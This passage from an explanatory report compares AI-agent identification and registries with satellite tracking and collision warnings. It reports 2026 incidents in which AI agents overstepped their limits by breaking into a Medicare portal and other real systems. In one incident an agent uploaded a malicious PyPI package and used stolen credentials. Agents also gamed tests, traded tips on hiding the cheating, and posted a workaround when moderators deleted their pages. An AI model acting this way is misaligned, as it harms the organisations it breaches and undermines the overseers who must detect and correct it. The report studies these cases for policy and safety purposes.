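Other decoys measure how much suspicious activity there is. *OllamaDrama* (Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis, 2026) reports on decoys that imitated Ollama, a program for running AI models on one's own computer. Over 84 days, they recorded 290,887 interactions from 2,793 network addresses. Most were automated searches for exposed servers and the models on them, though some visitors tried to mine cryptocurrency or misuse an agent's tools. Ordinary scanning scripts can do most of this, so the total is not a count of AI agents. Like NASA's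 fixed radars, the decoys sample only what passes them.

Researchers can also scan the internet for agent software that responds when contacted. *ASTELD* (2026) cites reports from late March 2026 of about 500,000 reachable copies of OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent. More than 15,000 of them had known flaws that would let an outsider run commands. OpenClaw is meant to run on the user's own device, unreachable from the internet, so scans mostly find copies that someone has made reachable and can't establish the total number.

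*Exposed by Design* (2026) examined servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way for agents to connect to tools and data. It found that 91.8 per cent of the tested servers did not use OAuth, a standard system for controlling access. Between two scans about 72 hours apart, 41.6 per cent of the confirmed servers disappeared. At that rate, half the list would be gone in about four days. These servers are tools for agents, not agents themselves, but a catalogue of agents built from scans would probably also go out of date faster than a list of satellites, which is still mostly correct after four days.

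### The records that companies hold

The best evidence about an undeclared agent may be in its supplier's records. If an agent uses a model that a company hosts, every decision it makes passes through that company's computers. The company can connect what the agent did to a customer's account, and a cloud provider knows who rented a machine. Suppliers can therefore track an agent as radar tracks a satellite, but outsiders can't see their records.

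The clearest public example is a 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, which OpenAI's agents carried out autonomously. Hadfield and colleagues report that the breach was eventually traceable to OpenAI. They expect other cases to be harder, particularly if a malicious user hides their identity or an AI with no human principal runs on poorly monitored computers. One success involving a large, well-known company is weak evidence that investigators could usually trace such attacks.

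Attackers' mistakes can also reveal which agent they used. Pasquini and colleagues describe a campaign in which the security firm Palo Alto Networks identified the model and the harness, but only because the attacker had accidentally left logs and configuration files exposed. If someone runs an open-weight model on their own computer and makes no such mistake, no supplier has a record of what the model did.

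An investigator may have leads other than an agent ID. In the case of the fraudulent phone calls, Chan and colleagues note that the police could also ask internet companies to trace the agents' network addresses. An ID might then only save time. It would be most valuable if the telephone company refused to connect calls from agents without one, because the evidence would then exist before the first complaint.

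### Why declaration is stronger for agents

For agents that do business with other people, a signed declaration is so far stronger evidence of identity than any observation, while for satellites observation is stronger for most purposes. This is mainly because outsiders can measure a satellite's orbit, which no other satellite shares, but an agent's fingerprint comes from its software. Thousands of other agents may run the same software, so two copies can look the same indefinitely, and the developer can change that software in the next update.

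Agents also need more cooperation from strangers than satellites in orbit do. The wholesaler can ask for a credential before every order, and banks and telephone companies can ask for one too.

An agent can break into a computer or post on an open forum without anyone's agreement, and is unlikely to volunteer a credential. The only evidence then comes from decoys, service logs and suppliers' records.

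Websites currently give agents little reason to declare themselves. Wang and colleagues turned on Cloudflare's free controls for AI bots, which fully blocked only one of their seven agents. That agent, Manus, was in Cloudflare's directory of verified bots, so the controls probably stopped it because it had identified itself. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026) tested four online merchants and similarly found that an assistant working in a person's browser could proceed where declared agents could not, though the test covered only one assistant and one person.

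A website that wants agents to identify themselves should therefore treat those with valid credentials at least as well as those without. It could use fingerprints to decide which visitors to ask for a credential, rather than which to block. If the software then mistook 275 of a shop's 10,000 human visitors for agents, those people would face an extra question but could still buy from the shop.

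## Who is warned, and who acts

A satellite operator can avoid a collision only if somebody predicts it, the warning reaches a person or program able to respond, and there is still time to move the satellite. When AI agents broke into several outside organisations' systems in 2026, most of the delay came before anyone sent a warning.

### From a close approach to a manoeuvre

Tracking organisations *screen* for conjunctions (predicted close approaches). Their computers project catalogued orbits several days ahead and list pairs of objects expected to pass within a set distance of each other. The operator of a listed satellite then receives a *conjunction data message*, a standard file that gives the time of closest approach, the predicted miss distance and the uncertainty in both positions.

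*A collision probability is not permission to maneuver* (Oktenli, 2026) explains that in NASA's process, analysts assess the risk of an encounter before anyone plans a manoeuvre. Moving uses fuel and interrupts the satellite's work. It may also create new conjunctions, so the operator has to share the new path for others to screen against.

Early warnings allow smaller manoeuvres, because a small change of speed takes a satellite further from its old predicted position with every orbit. An operator who reads the warning with one orbit left has to change the satellite's speed about 15 times as much as one who acts a day ahead.

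### How likely is a collision?

Satellites in low orbit usually pass each other at several kilometres per second, so analysts can treat their paths during the encounter as straight lines. They measure the miss in the plane perpendicular to the satellites' relative motion. The predicted miss has two components in that plane, μx and μy, with uncertainties σx and σy that combine the errors in both satellites' positions. The satellites collide if the true miss distance is less than R, the sum of their radii.

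When R is small compared with the uncertainties, the probability of a collision is roughly the area of the danger zone, πR², multiplied by the probability density at a miss of zero. For normally distributed errors, this gives

P ≈ R²/(2σxσy) · exp(−½(μx²/σx² + μy²/σy²))

Greater uncertainty lowers the chance of collision by spreading the possible positions over a larger area, which makes any one of them less likely, but it also raises that chance by making it more likely that the predicted miss is wrong. The table shows the result for a combined radius of 10 metres and a predicted miss of 200 metres along one axis, with the same uncertainty in both directions.

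| Uncertainty | Probability of collision | Above 1 in 10,000? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50 m | About 7 in 1,000,000 | No |
| 100 m | About 7 in 10,000 | Yes |
| 500 m | About 2 in 10,000 | Yes |
| 1,000 m | About 5 in 100,000 | No |

The probability is low when the uncertainty is 50 metres because the trackers have good evidence that the satellites will miss, but at 1,000 metres it is low because they hardly know where the satellites will be. An operator who acts only when the probability exceeds 1 in 10,000 would do nothing in either case, although better measurements might show that the second pair is heading for a collision.

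One safeguard is to calculate the worst case. If the uncertainty is equal in both directions, the collision probability is highest when the uncertainty equals the predicted miss distance of 200 metres divided by √2, or 141 metres. That probability is about 9 in 10,000, so the operator should ask for more tracking before dismissing the warning. Even the worst case depends on the predicted miss distance, which can also be wrong if the data is poor.

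ESA typically starts preparing a manoeuvre when the probability of collision exceeds 1 in 10,000, a common benchmark in the industry. SpaceX's Starlink satellites manoeuvre at 3 in 10 million. In the example above, the uncertainty would have to reach about 13 kilometres before the probability fell below SpaceX's threshold, so poor data is much less likely to hide a danger.

The drawback is the huge number of manoeuvres. In a July 2026 report cited by Oktenli, SpaceX told the US communications regulator that its satellites had made 207,152 in six months. For a fleet of about 11,000, that is roughly one per satellite every ten days. If every encounter had been exactly at the threshold, ignoring them all would have caused an average of 0.06 collisions in those six months, or about one every eight years. The true figure is probably higher because many encounters were presumably riskier, but nearly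 all the manoeuvres avoided satellites that would have missed anyway.

Two years earlier, Starlink satellites made nearly 50,000 manoeuvres in six months, according to *Space situational awareness in Southeast Asia* (Tsyrulneva, 2026). The increase is a poor measure of how much more dangerous orbit has become, because the fleet has grown and a lower threshold would also add manoeuvres.

Oktenli objects to letting software move a satellite solely because the collision probability crosses a threshold. Someone may have set that threshold years earlier, without knowing that the other satellite could also move or that its position data would be old. If thousands of satellites respond automatically, one fleet's manoeuvre can make another fleet's predictions wrong and prompt a second manoeuvre. Oktenli would let software make small corrections within agreed limits and narrow those limits when the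 data gets worse or operators cannot reach each other.

### The collision of 2009

On 10 February 2009, the American communications satellite Iridium 33 hit Kosmos 2251, a Russian military satellite that had stopped working years before. They were about 790 kilometres above Siberia and closing at nearly 12 kilometres per second. It was the first accidental collision between two intact satellites, and the American catalogue listed both.

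Nobody warned Iridium that this encounter needed action. At the time, the US military gave priority to crewed spacecraft and a limited number of other satellites, and did not routinely screen the Iridium fleet. CelesTrak, a website run by the orbital analyst T. S. Kelso, had used the public orbits to predict a miss of 584 metres, but it also listed other approaches that were predicted to be closer. An Iridium executive said in 2007 that the company received about 400 reports a week of objects passing within 5 kilometres. The company couldn't respond to them all, and with such poor data a manoeuvre might have caused a collision.

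The formula shows why this warning would not have stood out. With a combined radius of 10 metres and an uncertainty of 1 kilometre in each direction, a predicted miss of 584 metres gives a collision probability of about 4 in 100,000. The radius and uncertainty are illustrative, not the figures analysts had at the time. An operator using a threshold of 1 in 10,000 would not have moved its satellite, but one using SpaceX's present threshold would have. Only Iridium could have moved its satellite, because Kosmos 2251 no longer worked.

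The collision produced about 2,300 pieces large enough to catalogue. Over the next two years, the US military extended its screening to all working satellites and began warning operators around the world. In 2009, the commercial operator SES and the private successors to INTELSAT and INMARSAT founded the Space Data Association to exchange their satellites' positions and planned manoeuvres. Governments had failed to register the satellites of INTELSAT and INMARSAT.

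The UN Register still had no entry for Iridium 33 in December 2017, almost nine years after the collision, according to *Unregistered Satellites*. An entry would not have prevented it, because the satellite's owner was well known and the catalogue already listed its orbit.

The missing entry could have mattered in a dispute about responsibility. A Russian rocket had launched Iridium 33 from Kazakhstan, so Russia was a launching state for both satellites. Neither the United States nor Russia brought a claim under the Liability Convention.

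### Who shares warnings now

The US military still provides much of the world's tracking data through Space-Track and warns operators about close approaches. According to SpacePolicyOnline's *Senate Appropriators Retain Funding for NOAA's TraCSS Space Traffic System*, the military wants a civilian agency to serve non-military operators so that it can concentrate on its own mission. A presidential directive gave that job in 2018 to the Commerce Department, whose Office of Space Commerce is building the Traffic Coordination System for Space, or TraCSS.

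By October 2026 TraCSS had 87 pilot organisations with more than 11,380 satellites between them, according to the Office of Space Commerce's *Traffic Coordination System for Space*. That is roughly 70 per cent of all working satellites. In August it had 70 organisations with about 11,345 satellites, so the 17 newcomers brought about two satellites each. Such small operators are the least likely to have their own tracking networks. Twelve governments also have accounts.

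The Office of Space Commerce aimed to have TraCSS, its traffic coordination system, fully operational by January 2026, according to The Space Review's *Space traffic coordination's threat of derailment*. *TraCSS Traffic Coordination System Remains in Pilot Mode Due to Budget 'Uncertainty'* (Jewett, 2026) reports that the system was still in pilot mode in late August because of uncertainty about its budget.

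Congress gave the office $52.5 million for 2026, and the administration requested $11 million for 2027. FedScoop's *Space commerce official says TraCSS work continues despite budget uncertainty* reports that the office's director told a House hearing that work would continue under the smaller budget. The office is considering user fees and other ways to fund the work. In May a House committee approved a bill with $50 million for the office, according to isstracker.pl's *House bill restores funding for TraCSS*. One industry source told FedScoop that TraCSS was already essentially operational, regardless of how the office described it.

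Operators who use TraCSS still bear the risk of a bad or missing warning. The Office of Space Commerce provides the data "as is", does not promise uninterrupted access, and states that the US government is immune from lawsuits over it.

The European Union's Space Surveillance and Tracking programme (EU SST) also warns operators, and it has published a joint study with TraCSS on exchanging operational information. The EU is seeking a contractor for a platform to coordinate space traffic (EUSPA's *Space Traffic Coordination Platform (STCP)*). SpaceX also offers a free safety service to other commercial operators, which it expanded in August (SatNews' *SpaceX Expands 'Stargaze' Free Space Safety Service for Commercial Satellite Operators* (2026)).

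An operator warned by several services can compare their predictions, but their warnings about the same encounter may conflict. A UN group is working on an international framework for space situational awareness. Space Intel Report wrote on 1 July 2026 that the group planned its first report that month, and that governments disagreed about the private sector. That disagreement affects any workable framework because private companies operate most satellites and increasingly do the tracking.

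### Missing plans and unanswered messages

Operators and governments often don't publish the most useful information. The public orbits on Space-Track lack the uncertainty figures needed to calculate the probability of a collision, though operators receive these figures in conjunction messages. Governments also withhold the orbits of some military satellites. Companies may keep their manoeuvre plans private to protect commercial information, or may have no system for sharing them.

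Radar cannot detect a manoeuvre before it happens, but an operator can include planned manoeuvres in an *ephemeris*, a table of where a satellite will be at particular times. SpaceX considers unshared ephemeris data the main collision hazard in low orbit, according to SatNews' *SpaceX Identifies Unshared Ephemeris Data as Primary Orbital Collision Hazard* (2026). SpaceX has an interest in other operators sharing more, since its fleet has to avoid their satellites, but the reasoning is sound. If two operators respond to the same predicted close approach by moving their satellites without telling each other, the satellites can end up on a new collision course.

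Contact details matter because two satellite operators may have only hours to agree on who will move. In 2019 ESA and SpaceX exchanged emails about an encounter between the Aeolus weather satellite and a Starlink satellite. The collision probability was then about 1 in 50,000, and neither side planned to move. It later rose above 1 in 10,000. Although each side knew who operated the other satellite and had an address for them, a bug in SpaceX's paging system kept the operator on duty from seeing the new messages. ESA moved Aeolus.

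### What happened with AI agents in 2026

In June 2026 an agent running inside OpenAI was assigned to research medical spending. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), it first tried and failed to get non-public data from an Australian health institute. It then turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance, and found a way to make the server run its instructions without an account or password.

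The agent obtained both public and non-public files (Coker, 2026, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*). OpenAI told the government that it had found no evidence of access to patient records. *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* (Hollingworth, 2026) reports that three other government systems may also have been compromised.

The breach happened on 19 June. OpenAI's security team searched billions of old runs and had documented the breach by 12 August. On 10 September the company emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an inbox for tip-offs from the public. Staff checked that inbox once a day and saw the message almost 36 hours after it was sent. The prime minister's office and national cyber security officials learned of the breach nine days after the email.

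The news therefore took 92 days to reach the prime minister's office. OpenAI accounted for 83 of those days, with up to 54 passing before it documented the breach and at least 29 more before it sent the email. The last 9 passed inside the Australian government. A better inbox could have saved a day or two, which would have been valuable if the agent had still been active.

Anthropic found similar incidents in tests of its Claude models. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access. A misconfiguration had left the connection open, and the models broke into the systems of three real organisations. In the most serious case, Claude Opus 4.7 reached a database with several hundred rows of a company's production data.

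Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public collection of Python software. In the hour or so before PyPI's automatic security removed the package, 15 real systems installed and ran it. One of those systems belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from that system to get further into the company's network. Anthropic learned of this only when it later searched its records, so PyPI removed the package without knowing whose agent had uploaded it.

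| Incident | When it happened | When the developer found it | When others learned of it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Medicare portal (OpenAI) | 19 June | By 12 August | OpenAI emailed the agency on 10 September |
| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | July | About a week after the breach | OpenAI made it public on 21 July |
| German wiki (OpenAI) | About two months in 2026 | OpenAI has not said | OpenAI confirmed it after Reuters reported it |
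| Three Claude incidents | From April | 24 July | Anthropic notified the organisations it could reach on 27 July |
| Fourth Claude incident | January | August | Anthropic has since notified those affected, but gave no date |

Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) lists OpenAI's slow discovery of the attack as one of the main findings. Anthropic started its own search because of OpenAI's disclosure and found three incidents within two days. A public report can therefore lead other companies to look for the same problem, even when it comes too late to help the original victim.

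Anthropic took three days to send notices after finding the three incidents, while OpenAI took at least 29 days in the Medicare case. The first two organisations Anthropic reached had not noticed anything. The third was harder to contact.

These cases come from two companies that searched their records and published what they found. The cases don't show how often agents break into systems, and companies that haven't searched may have had just as many incidents. The UK's AI Security Institute also reported an incident on 4 August from its testing of Claude Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The institute had deliberately given the model internet access for that test.

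### What an ID would have changed

An agent ID would probably have helped most in the German case. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) describes how OpenAI's agents used DseWiki, a largely dormant programming site, as a message board. They made more than 15,000 edits, many of them tips on cheating in the tests they were taking and hiding the cheating from people. When moderators began deleting the pages in June, one agent posted a workaround for the others.

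About half of the accounts had names referring to OpenAI, such as "OpenAIResearcher". Anyone can choose a name like that, so the names did not prove who was running the agents. A signed credential would have proved it, and an emergency contact attached to the credential would have given the moderators somebody to call. The edits stopped abruptly after visitors connected with OpenAI looked at the site, and the independent researchers who studied the case took this as a sign that the company had stepped in. If they are right, a call in June might have ended the problem sooner.

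But the agents were trying to hide, and might have left out a credential if they could. DseWiki would have had to recognise agents posing as people and refuse edits from any agent without a credential. A small volunteer site is unlikely to have software for that.

In the Medicare case, an ID would have helped only after somebody noticed the breach. If the portal had recorded a signed ID with each request, investigators could have traced the agent to OpenAI without waiting for an email. But nothing in the timeline published by Information Age suggests that Services Australia knew of the breach before OpenAI's message arrived.

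In the Claude tests, a developer's gateway could have attached an ID to everything the agents sent to the internet. But Anthropic and its testing partner believed the agents had no internet connection, so they would have had no reason to install such a gateway. Blocking all unapproved connections would have been a better safeguard because it wouldn't have depended on anyone remembering to label the traffic.

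The PyPI case also shows the weakness of simple identity checks. Mythos 5 needed an email address to open an account, and the first email providers it tried required a phone number. The model couldn't get one, so this requirement stopped it until it found a free provider that didn't have the same rule. A credential tied to a known deployer would have been much harder to replace.

A conjunction warning goes to two operators whose satellites are both in the catalogue. A developer that finds one of its agents has broken into an organisation's systems has to find the right person to tell there, and that organisation may run no agents and so would not be in any agent registry. A registry could therefore help victims contact developers, but would not help developers contact victims. National cyber security agencies could fill this gap by passing on urgent notices and checking that somebody has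 read them.

Who can stop an agent also depends on where it operates. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes agents under one organisation's control, agents that several organisations run under shared rules, and agents in open environments with no central authority. One organisation can shut down all its own agents. In the Medicare case, OpenAI could stop the agent and Services Australia could close the portal, but neither could do both.

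Just as a collision probability should not by itself move a satellite, complaints about an agent should not automatically shut it down. Otherwise, a competitor could stop a rival's agent by sending false reports. A deployer could immediately suspend the ability the complaint concerns, such as making payments, while someone checks the evidence. Full shutdown would need stronger evidence or a greater danger, and the deployer should decide in advance who may order it outside working hours.

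### Duties to report

Developers in the United States had no legal duty to disclose these incidents, according to Nolan. In the European Union, Article 55 of the AI Act obliges companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models to tell the AI Office about serious incidents. They have 15 days to do so, or two days in the gravest cases. The European Commission confirmed it had received a report from OpenAI about the German wiki but would not say when.

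A 15-day limit running from 12 August would have expired two weeks before OpenAI sent its email about the Medicare breach. But a report to the AI Office would not have warned Services Australia, which needed to repair its server. The law should separate the duty to warn the victim, with a deadline of hours, from the duty to report to a regulator, with a longer deadline. A deadline that starts at discovery also would not have shortened the time OpenAI took to find the breach, and it could give a careless company a reason not to look for breaches.

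OpenAI published a voluntary framework on 16 September for tracking, investigating and disclosing unexpected model behaviour (*Our framework for reporting model misalignment*). It released six incident reports at the same time (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). The company had earlier argued that the industry lacked a standard for such disclosures. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, which monitors AI companies, told Nolan that voluntary disclosure has limits and that lawmakers should extend existing transparency laws to cover these events.

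A first notice to a victim can be short. It should give the time of the access, the systems the agent reached, the network addresses it used and a person to call. Conjunction messages are a good model because operators receive an early estimate and then updates as the data improves.

A developer need not explain an agent's behaviour before warning the victims. Anthropic said in July that its incidents were closer to operational failures than to failures of the models' alignment. After a longer investigation, it concluded that the models had dismissed evidence that their targets were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. The victims still needed the July notice, which was more useful to them for identifying the systems the models had reached than for explaining the models' behaviour.

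### Logs

Both companies found most of these incidents in execution logs, which record what an agent did step by step. The evidence had existed for weeks or months before anyone looked at it. Anthropic's first search covered 141,006 test runs but missed a set of runs that also had internet access, so the company didn't find the January incident until August.

The company then searched about 481 million transcripts in two stages. Simple software looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2 per cent, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar severity. Conjunction screening also uses a quick test to narrow down a huge number of possibilities before detailed analysis, but it runs continuously and predicts future close approaches. A log records only what an agent has already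 done, so it is useful as a warning only if somebody checks it while the agent is still running.

Logs should record an agent's actions as well as its stated reasons. Anthropic found in testing that a new monitor, which reads a model's reasoning after the fact, would have missed the PyPI incident because Mythos 5's reasoning led the monitor to classify the environment as simulated. A record of the upload itself would be harder to dismiss. Anthropic says its new live monitors, which can block an action as it happens, reliably catch such behaviour.

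The January incident also sets a minimum for how long companies should keep logs. Anthropic found it about seven months later, so a company that deleted its logs after 90 days would have lost the evidence. Keeping logs permanently would create a different danger, because they may contain users' private information and passwords that an agent came across. Keeping them for a year would have covered every case here, and companies could keep the logs of known incidents for longer.

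Outside investigators need access to the logs too, since a developer may have reasons to describe an incident favourably. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI brought in two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research. According to Nolan, OpenAI limited their review to roughly the week of the breach and gave them a few days in its offices. The review did not cover a separate compromise of OpenAI's own systems that continued after that week. Anthropic's agreement with METR runs for an initial eight weeks and includes transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. In both cases, METR had no power to demand more than the company under investigation agreed to.

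## What makes anyone register, and what it costs

The Registration Convention has no inspector and no penalty for a state that fails to file. Allison (2023), in *ITU’s Evolving Regulatory Regime for Satellite Registration*, counts both gaps among its weaknesses. Governments still register most satellites because they control who may launch and because filing an entry takes little effort. Nobody needs a launch licence to run an AI agent, so proponents of agent registries have had to look for other incentives.

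### Why states file anyway

A satellite company has more reason to cooperate with registration than its government does. Governments have to authorise their companies' activities in space, so a regulator can demand registration details from anyone who wants a licence. In 2021, for example, China told the owners of very small satellites to submit their details at launch and whenever a satellite's condition changes. A company that ignores such a rule risks trouble with its next launch, while a government that collects the details and never sends them to the UN faces no comparable risk.

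A government can also ask about registration when a satellite operator seeks radio frequencies. Every operator needs its government's help to obtain them, usually years before launch. Glaude, Marchetti and O'Donnell (2025), in *Critical registrations along the satellite lifecycle*, advise new projects to choose the country of registration at the same early stage.

Habit probably explains much of the rest. More than forty states and three international organisations have told the UN that they keep a registry, and states that never joined the convention also send in details. Allison suggests that registration is so widespread that it may have become customary law, which can bind states outside the convention. That would extend the duty to more states but would not make it easier to enforce.

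Masson-Zwaan and colleagues propose a stronger incentive, making registration a condition of market access. Brazil, for example, would let a foreign company sell satellite internet there only if the launching state had registered the satellites. The company would then press its own government to register them.

The rule could punish companies for their governments' delays. The United States took 150 days to send the UN the details of one group of Starlink satellites launched in May 2025. If Brazil had insisted on a completed registration, those satellites could not have served Brazilian customers for five months, even if SpaceX had submitted its paperwork on the first day. Brazil could avoid this by accepting proof that the company had given its government the details. The rule would also not affect military satellites, which don't need foreign customers.

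A law the European Commission proposed in June 2025 would similarly require non-EU companies to join a Union register and obtain an electronic certificate before offering space services in the EU, according to Heuking's *Reaching Wide* (2025). Greenberg Traurig's *The EU Space Act* adds that suppliers of satellite data and collision warnings might not have to apply but would still have continuing duties.

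The International Center for Law & Economics (2025) objects that the EU proposal's registration requirements discriminate against American companies with large constellations. A country could more easily defend the rule that Masson-Zwaan and colleagues suggest if it applied the same test to its own companies. A committee of the European Parliament backed the EU proposal in November 2026 (The Brussels Times, *MEPs back EU ‘Space Act’ as orbital congestion doubles in three years*, 2026), but the proposal is not yet law, so there is no evidence yet of how well the condition works.

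### Frequency filings and paper satellites

States are eager to join the register kept by the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency that coordinates the use of radio frequencies. A state files its plans before launch, and the ITU publishes them so that other states can check for interference with their systems. Most frequencies go to whoever files first. Once the ITU has approved and recorded a frequency, other states must take it into account when they assign theirs. The operator of a station that breaks the rules must immediately end any interference it causes to a recorded station.

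| | UN register of space objects | ITU frequency register |
| --- | --- | --- |
| When a state files | After launch | During the design stage |
| What the state gains | Jurisdiction over the object | Protection from interference |
| If the satellite stops working | The entry may stay unchanged | The ITU may cancel the entry |
| Membership | 78 parties | 193 member states |
| Changes to the rules | None to the convention's text | About every four years |

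The protection lasts only while the operator uses the frequency as described. A state must tell the ITU if use stops for six months or longer, and normally has three years to resume. If the ITU learns that a frequency is idle, it asks the state for an explanation and can cancel the entry. A board reviews the cancellation, and the state can appeal to the next treaty conference.

States and companies also claim frequencies for satellites that may never exist, because an early filing is valuable and fairly easy to make. Rwanda filed for a constellation of 337,320 satellites, about 21 times the number now working in orbit, and has launched none of them. Hill's *Weekly Wrap* also describes SpaceX's 2023 filing through Tonga for 29,998 satellites and a Chinese consortium's filing for 203,000 in late December 2025. Most of the Chinese total belongs to two constellations of 96,714 satellites each.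 The consortium filed for both one day before it was formally registered. Advanced Television's *China files for 244,000 satellites with ITU* (2026) puts the Chinese total higher and estimates that at most 1,900 Chinese-made satellites are in orbit.

In 2019 the ITU's members tightened the rules for large communications constellations in certain frequency bands. An operator still has seven years to put its first satellite into use, but must then deploy 10 per cent of the constellation by year 9, 50 per cent by year 12 and all of it by year 14. One of the Chinese constellations, with 96,714 satellites, would need one in use by year 7 and about 9,700 deployed by year 9. The ITU reduces the claim of any operator that misses a milestone, but by then the operator may have held the frequencies for nine years.

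Some of these filers may intend to launch, so the numbers don't prove that the reward causes the excess. The contrast with the UN register suggests that it might, since an entry there gives nobody priority over a scarce resource and the register lists very few satellites that don't exist. Hill asks whether the ITU should charge market-based fees, which would discourage speculative claims but could make it harder for poorer countries to reserve frequencies they will need later.

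An agent registry could avoid most of this problem by offering a benefit that owners don't have to compete for, such as easier access to websites. It would still need to remove unused entries. The blockchain registry ERC-8004 already has many entries that appear to be placeholders, and a registry that handed out desirable names would probably also attract speculators.

### Making sellers and banks check

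Hadfield would require the people and companies that deal with agents to check that the agents are registered. Employers already face penalties if they don't check that a new worker may legally work in the country, and banks must check that a business customer is registered. If wholesalers had a similar duty, it would be hard for an unregistered agent to buy anything. The government would have far less monitoring to do, and foreign agents would need to register to reach the market.

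The same duty would let the authorities shut down an agent that broke the law. They could cancel its registration, and every seller that checked would refuse its next order.

How well revoking an agent's registration works depends on how many sellers check for it. If 95 per cent of bicycle-parts suppliers check, a cheat's agent that has lost its registration would have to try 20 suppliers, on average, to find one that doesn't, which might take a few minutes. Revocation is much more effective where an agent needs a service that only a few closely regulated companies provide, such as a bank account.

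Revocation would also achieve little if a cheating owner could register a new agent the same day. The registry would have to suspend the owner's right to register as well, which would require knowing who the owner was. Revocation stops only those dealings in which somebody checks the registration. The OpenAI agent that broke into Australia's Medicare portal in June 2026 did so without an account, so cancelling a registration would not have kept it out.

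In their August 2026 essay *Capitalizing Untethered AI Agents*, Tyler Cowen and Sonia Farrell Pearson consider a harsher rule for agents that nobody can trace to a responsible person. Under this rule, anyone who deals with an unregistered agent might become liable for what it does. They borrow the legal scholar Shruti Rajagopalan's comparison of such an agent to a ship without a nationality, which the law presumes to be acting unlawfully and which every port may turn away. They would apply the rule first to companies that rent out computing power, since no agent can run without it.

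Liability for everything the agent does seems too severe for an ordinary seller. If the wholesaler in Rotterdam sold 600 lamps to an unregistered agent that had also emptied somebody's bank account, the wholesaler could owe far more than the lamps were worth. A fixed penalty for failing to check would give it a reason to be careful without making it pay for the theft. Fuller liability is easier to justify for a cloud company that keeps the agent running after learning of the theft.

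### Limits on agents without an ID

Chan and colleagues prefer restricting agents without IDs to banning them. A service could let such an agent continue at a reduced rate, slow enough to limit the damage but fast enough for a person to use the service normally. They would concentrate ID requirements on large financial transactions and on contact with people, for example by telephone or through websites that hire people for small tasks. Governments could require the most important services to use IDs, and other companies could do so voluntarily.

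Suppose a telephone company limits callers without an ID to 20 calls a day. A fraudster who wants to make 10,000 calls a day would need 500 accounts. Getting them is hard if each account requires a verified address, but easy if software can open one in seconds.

Payment limits have a similar weakness. If sellers must ask for an ID only above €1,000, a buyer can avoid the check by splitting a €9,000 order into ten payments of €900 to different sellers. None of the sellers would know about the other payments, but the bank could add them up, so the duty to check IDs suits banks better than sellers.

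Services could also reward agents that identify themselves. Many websites use CAPTCHAs, tests meant to tell people from software, and Chan and colleagues suggest that an agent with an ID could skip them. A visitor who failed the test would have to show an ID or accept slower service. Chan and colleagues regard this as a temporary measure because software is getting better at passing the tests. It would also inconvenience people who fail by mistake.

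They point to encrypted web connections as an example of a standard that spread without central enforcement. Browsers warned users about unencrypted sites, which gave website owners a reason to adopt encryption. Agent software could similarly warn its user before dealing with an unidentified agent. But a browser warning leads to a fairly clear decision, whereas nobody has settled which facts about an agent would justify refusing to deal with it.

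Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) also want stricter requirements for riskier actions. People need identification to open a bank account but not to pay in cash. Similarly, an agent might need it to rent AI chips or order biological materials. They believe companies could start with existing and proposed technical standards, without a new law or government agency.

They also warn that strict rules for ordinary payments could drive agents to cryptocurrency, where identity checks are weaker and payments are hard to reverse. Developers could train their agents to refuse cryptocurrency unless a person explicitly authorised it. This would help with agents from cooperative developers, but the owner of an open-weight model could train the refusal out.

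### Bonds and insurance

Werbach (2026), in *Agents, Inc*, proposes three levels of registration, with greater benefits and obligations at each.

| Level | What the owner does | What others gain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Basic | Obtains a unique identifier | They can identify the agent in a legal claim |
| Standard | Registers the agent as a legal object with defined attributes, in return for legal protections | They have a clearer legal basis for dealing with it |
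| Full | Posts a surety bond and adopts a contract for resolving disputes | Money is available if the agent causes a loss |

A surety bond pays a creditor if the person who bought the bond doesn't. Both people and software would be able to read the disputes contract. At the highest level, the wholesaler might recover its €9,000 from the bond without suing the owner in a foreign court. At the lowest level, the wholesaler would have an identifier to put in a legal claim, but no assurance of being paid.

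The middle level depends on owners wanting the legal protections, which include limited liability. Like the liability shield in Delaware's draft law, these protections would attract owners with assets to protect, but not cheats who prefer to stay anonymous.

Werbach expects registration to give insurers the information they need, so that a market in AI insurance could sustain the system without a government mandate. For this to work, premiums have to reflect each agent's risk. Suppose an insurer covers 900 careful agents that each cause an average of €20 of losses a year, and 100 careless ones that each cause €500. If it can tell them apart, it can base each group's premium on that group's losses. If careless owners can drop an agent's bad record by registering it again, the insurer has to charge everyone about €68. Careful owners would then pay more than three times their expected losses,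 and some would cancel their policies.

Cowen and Pearson raise this danger when they ask whether an agent could abandon its legal identity after a claim. An insurer could partly solve the problem by keeping the record under the owner instead of the agent, if someone had verified the owner's identity, but that would not help with agents that have no owner. Cowen and Pearson also note that insurance can make people less careful, and that insurers' usual remedies, such as raising premiums, fail if the insured can leave its history behind.

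It is also difficult to set the size of the bond. A €1,000 bond would cover only a ninth of the wholesaler's loss, but a €100,000 bond would shut out most small firms. The required bond could rise with the amount an agent may spend, with no bond required for an agent limited to €500 a month.

A small fee on each transaction could discourage mass abuse without identifying anybody. Broughel, in a published reply to Cowen and Pearson, compares this with charging a penny per email. Ten million spam messages would cost $100,000, while somebody who sent 50 would pay 50 cents. Nobody managed to tax email because there was no convenient place to collect the money, but agents' transactions already pass through cloud and payment companies that send bills. The fee would do little against an agent that makes one large fraudulent purchase.

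### A private registry

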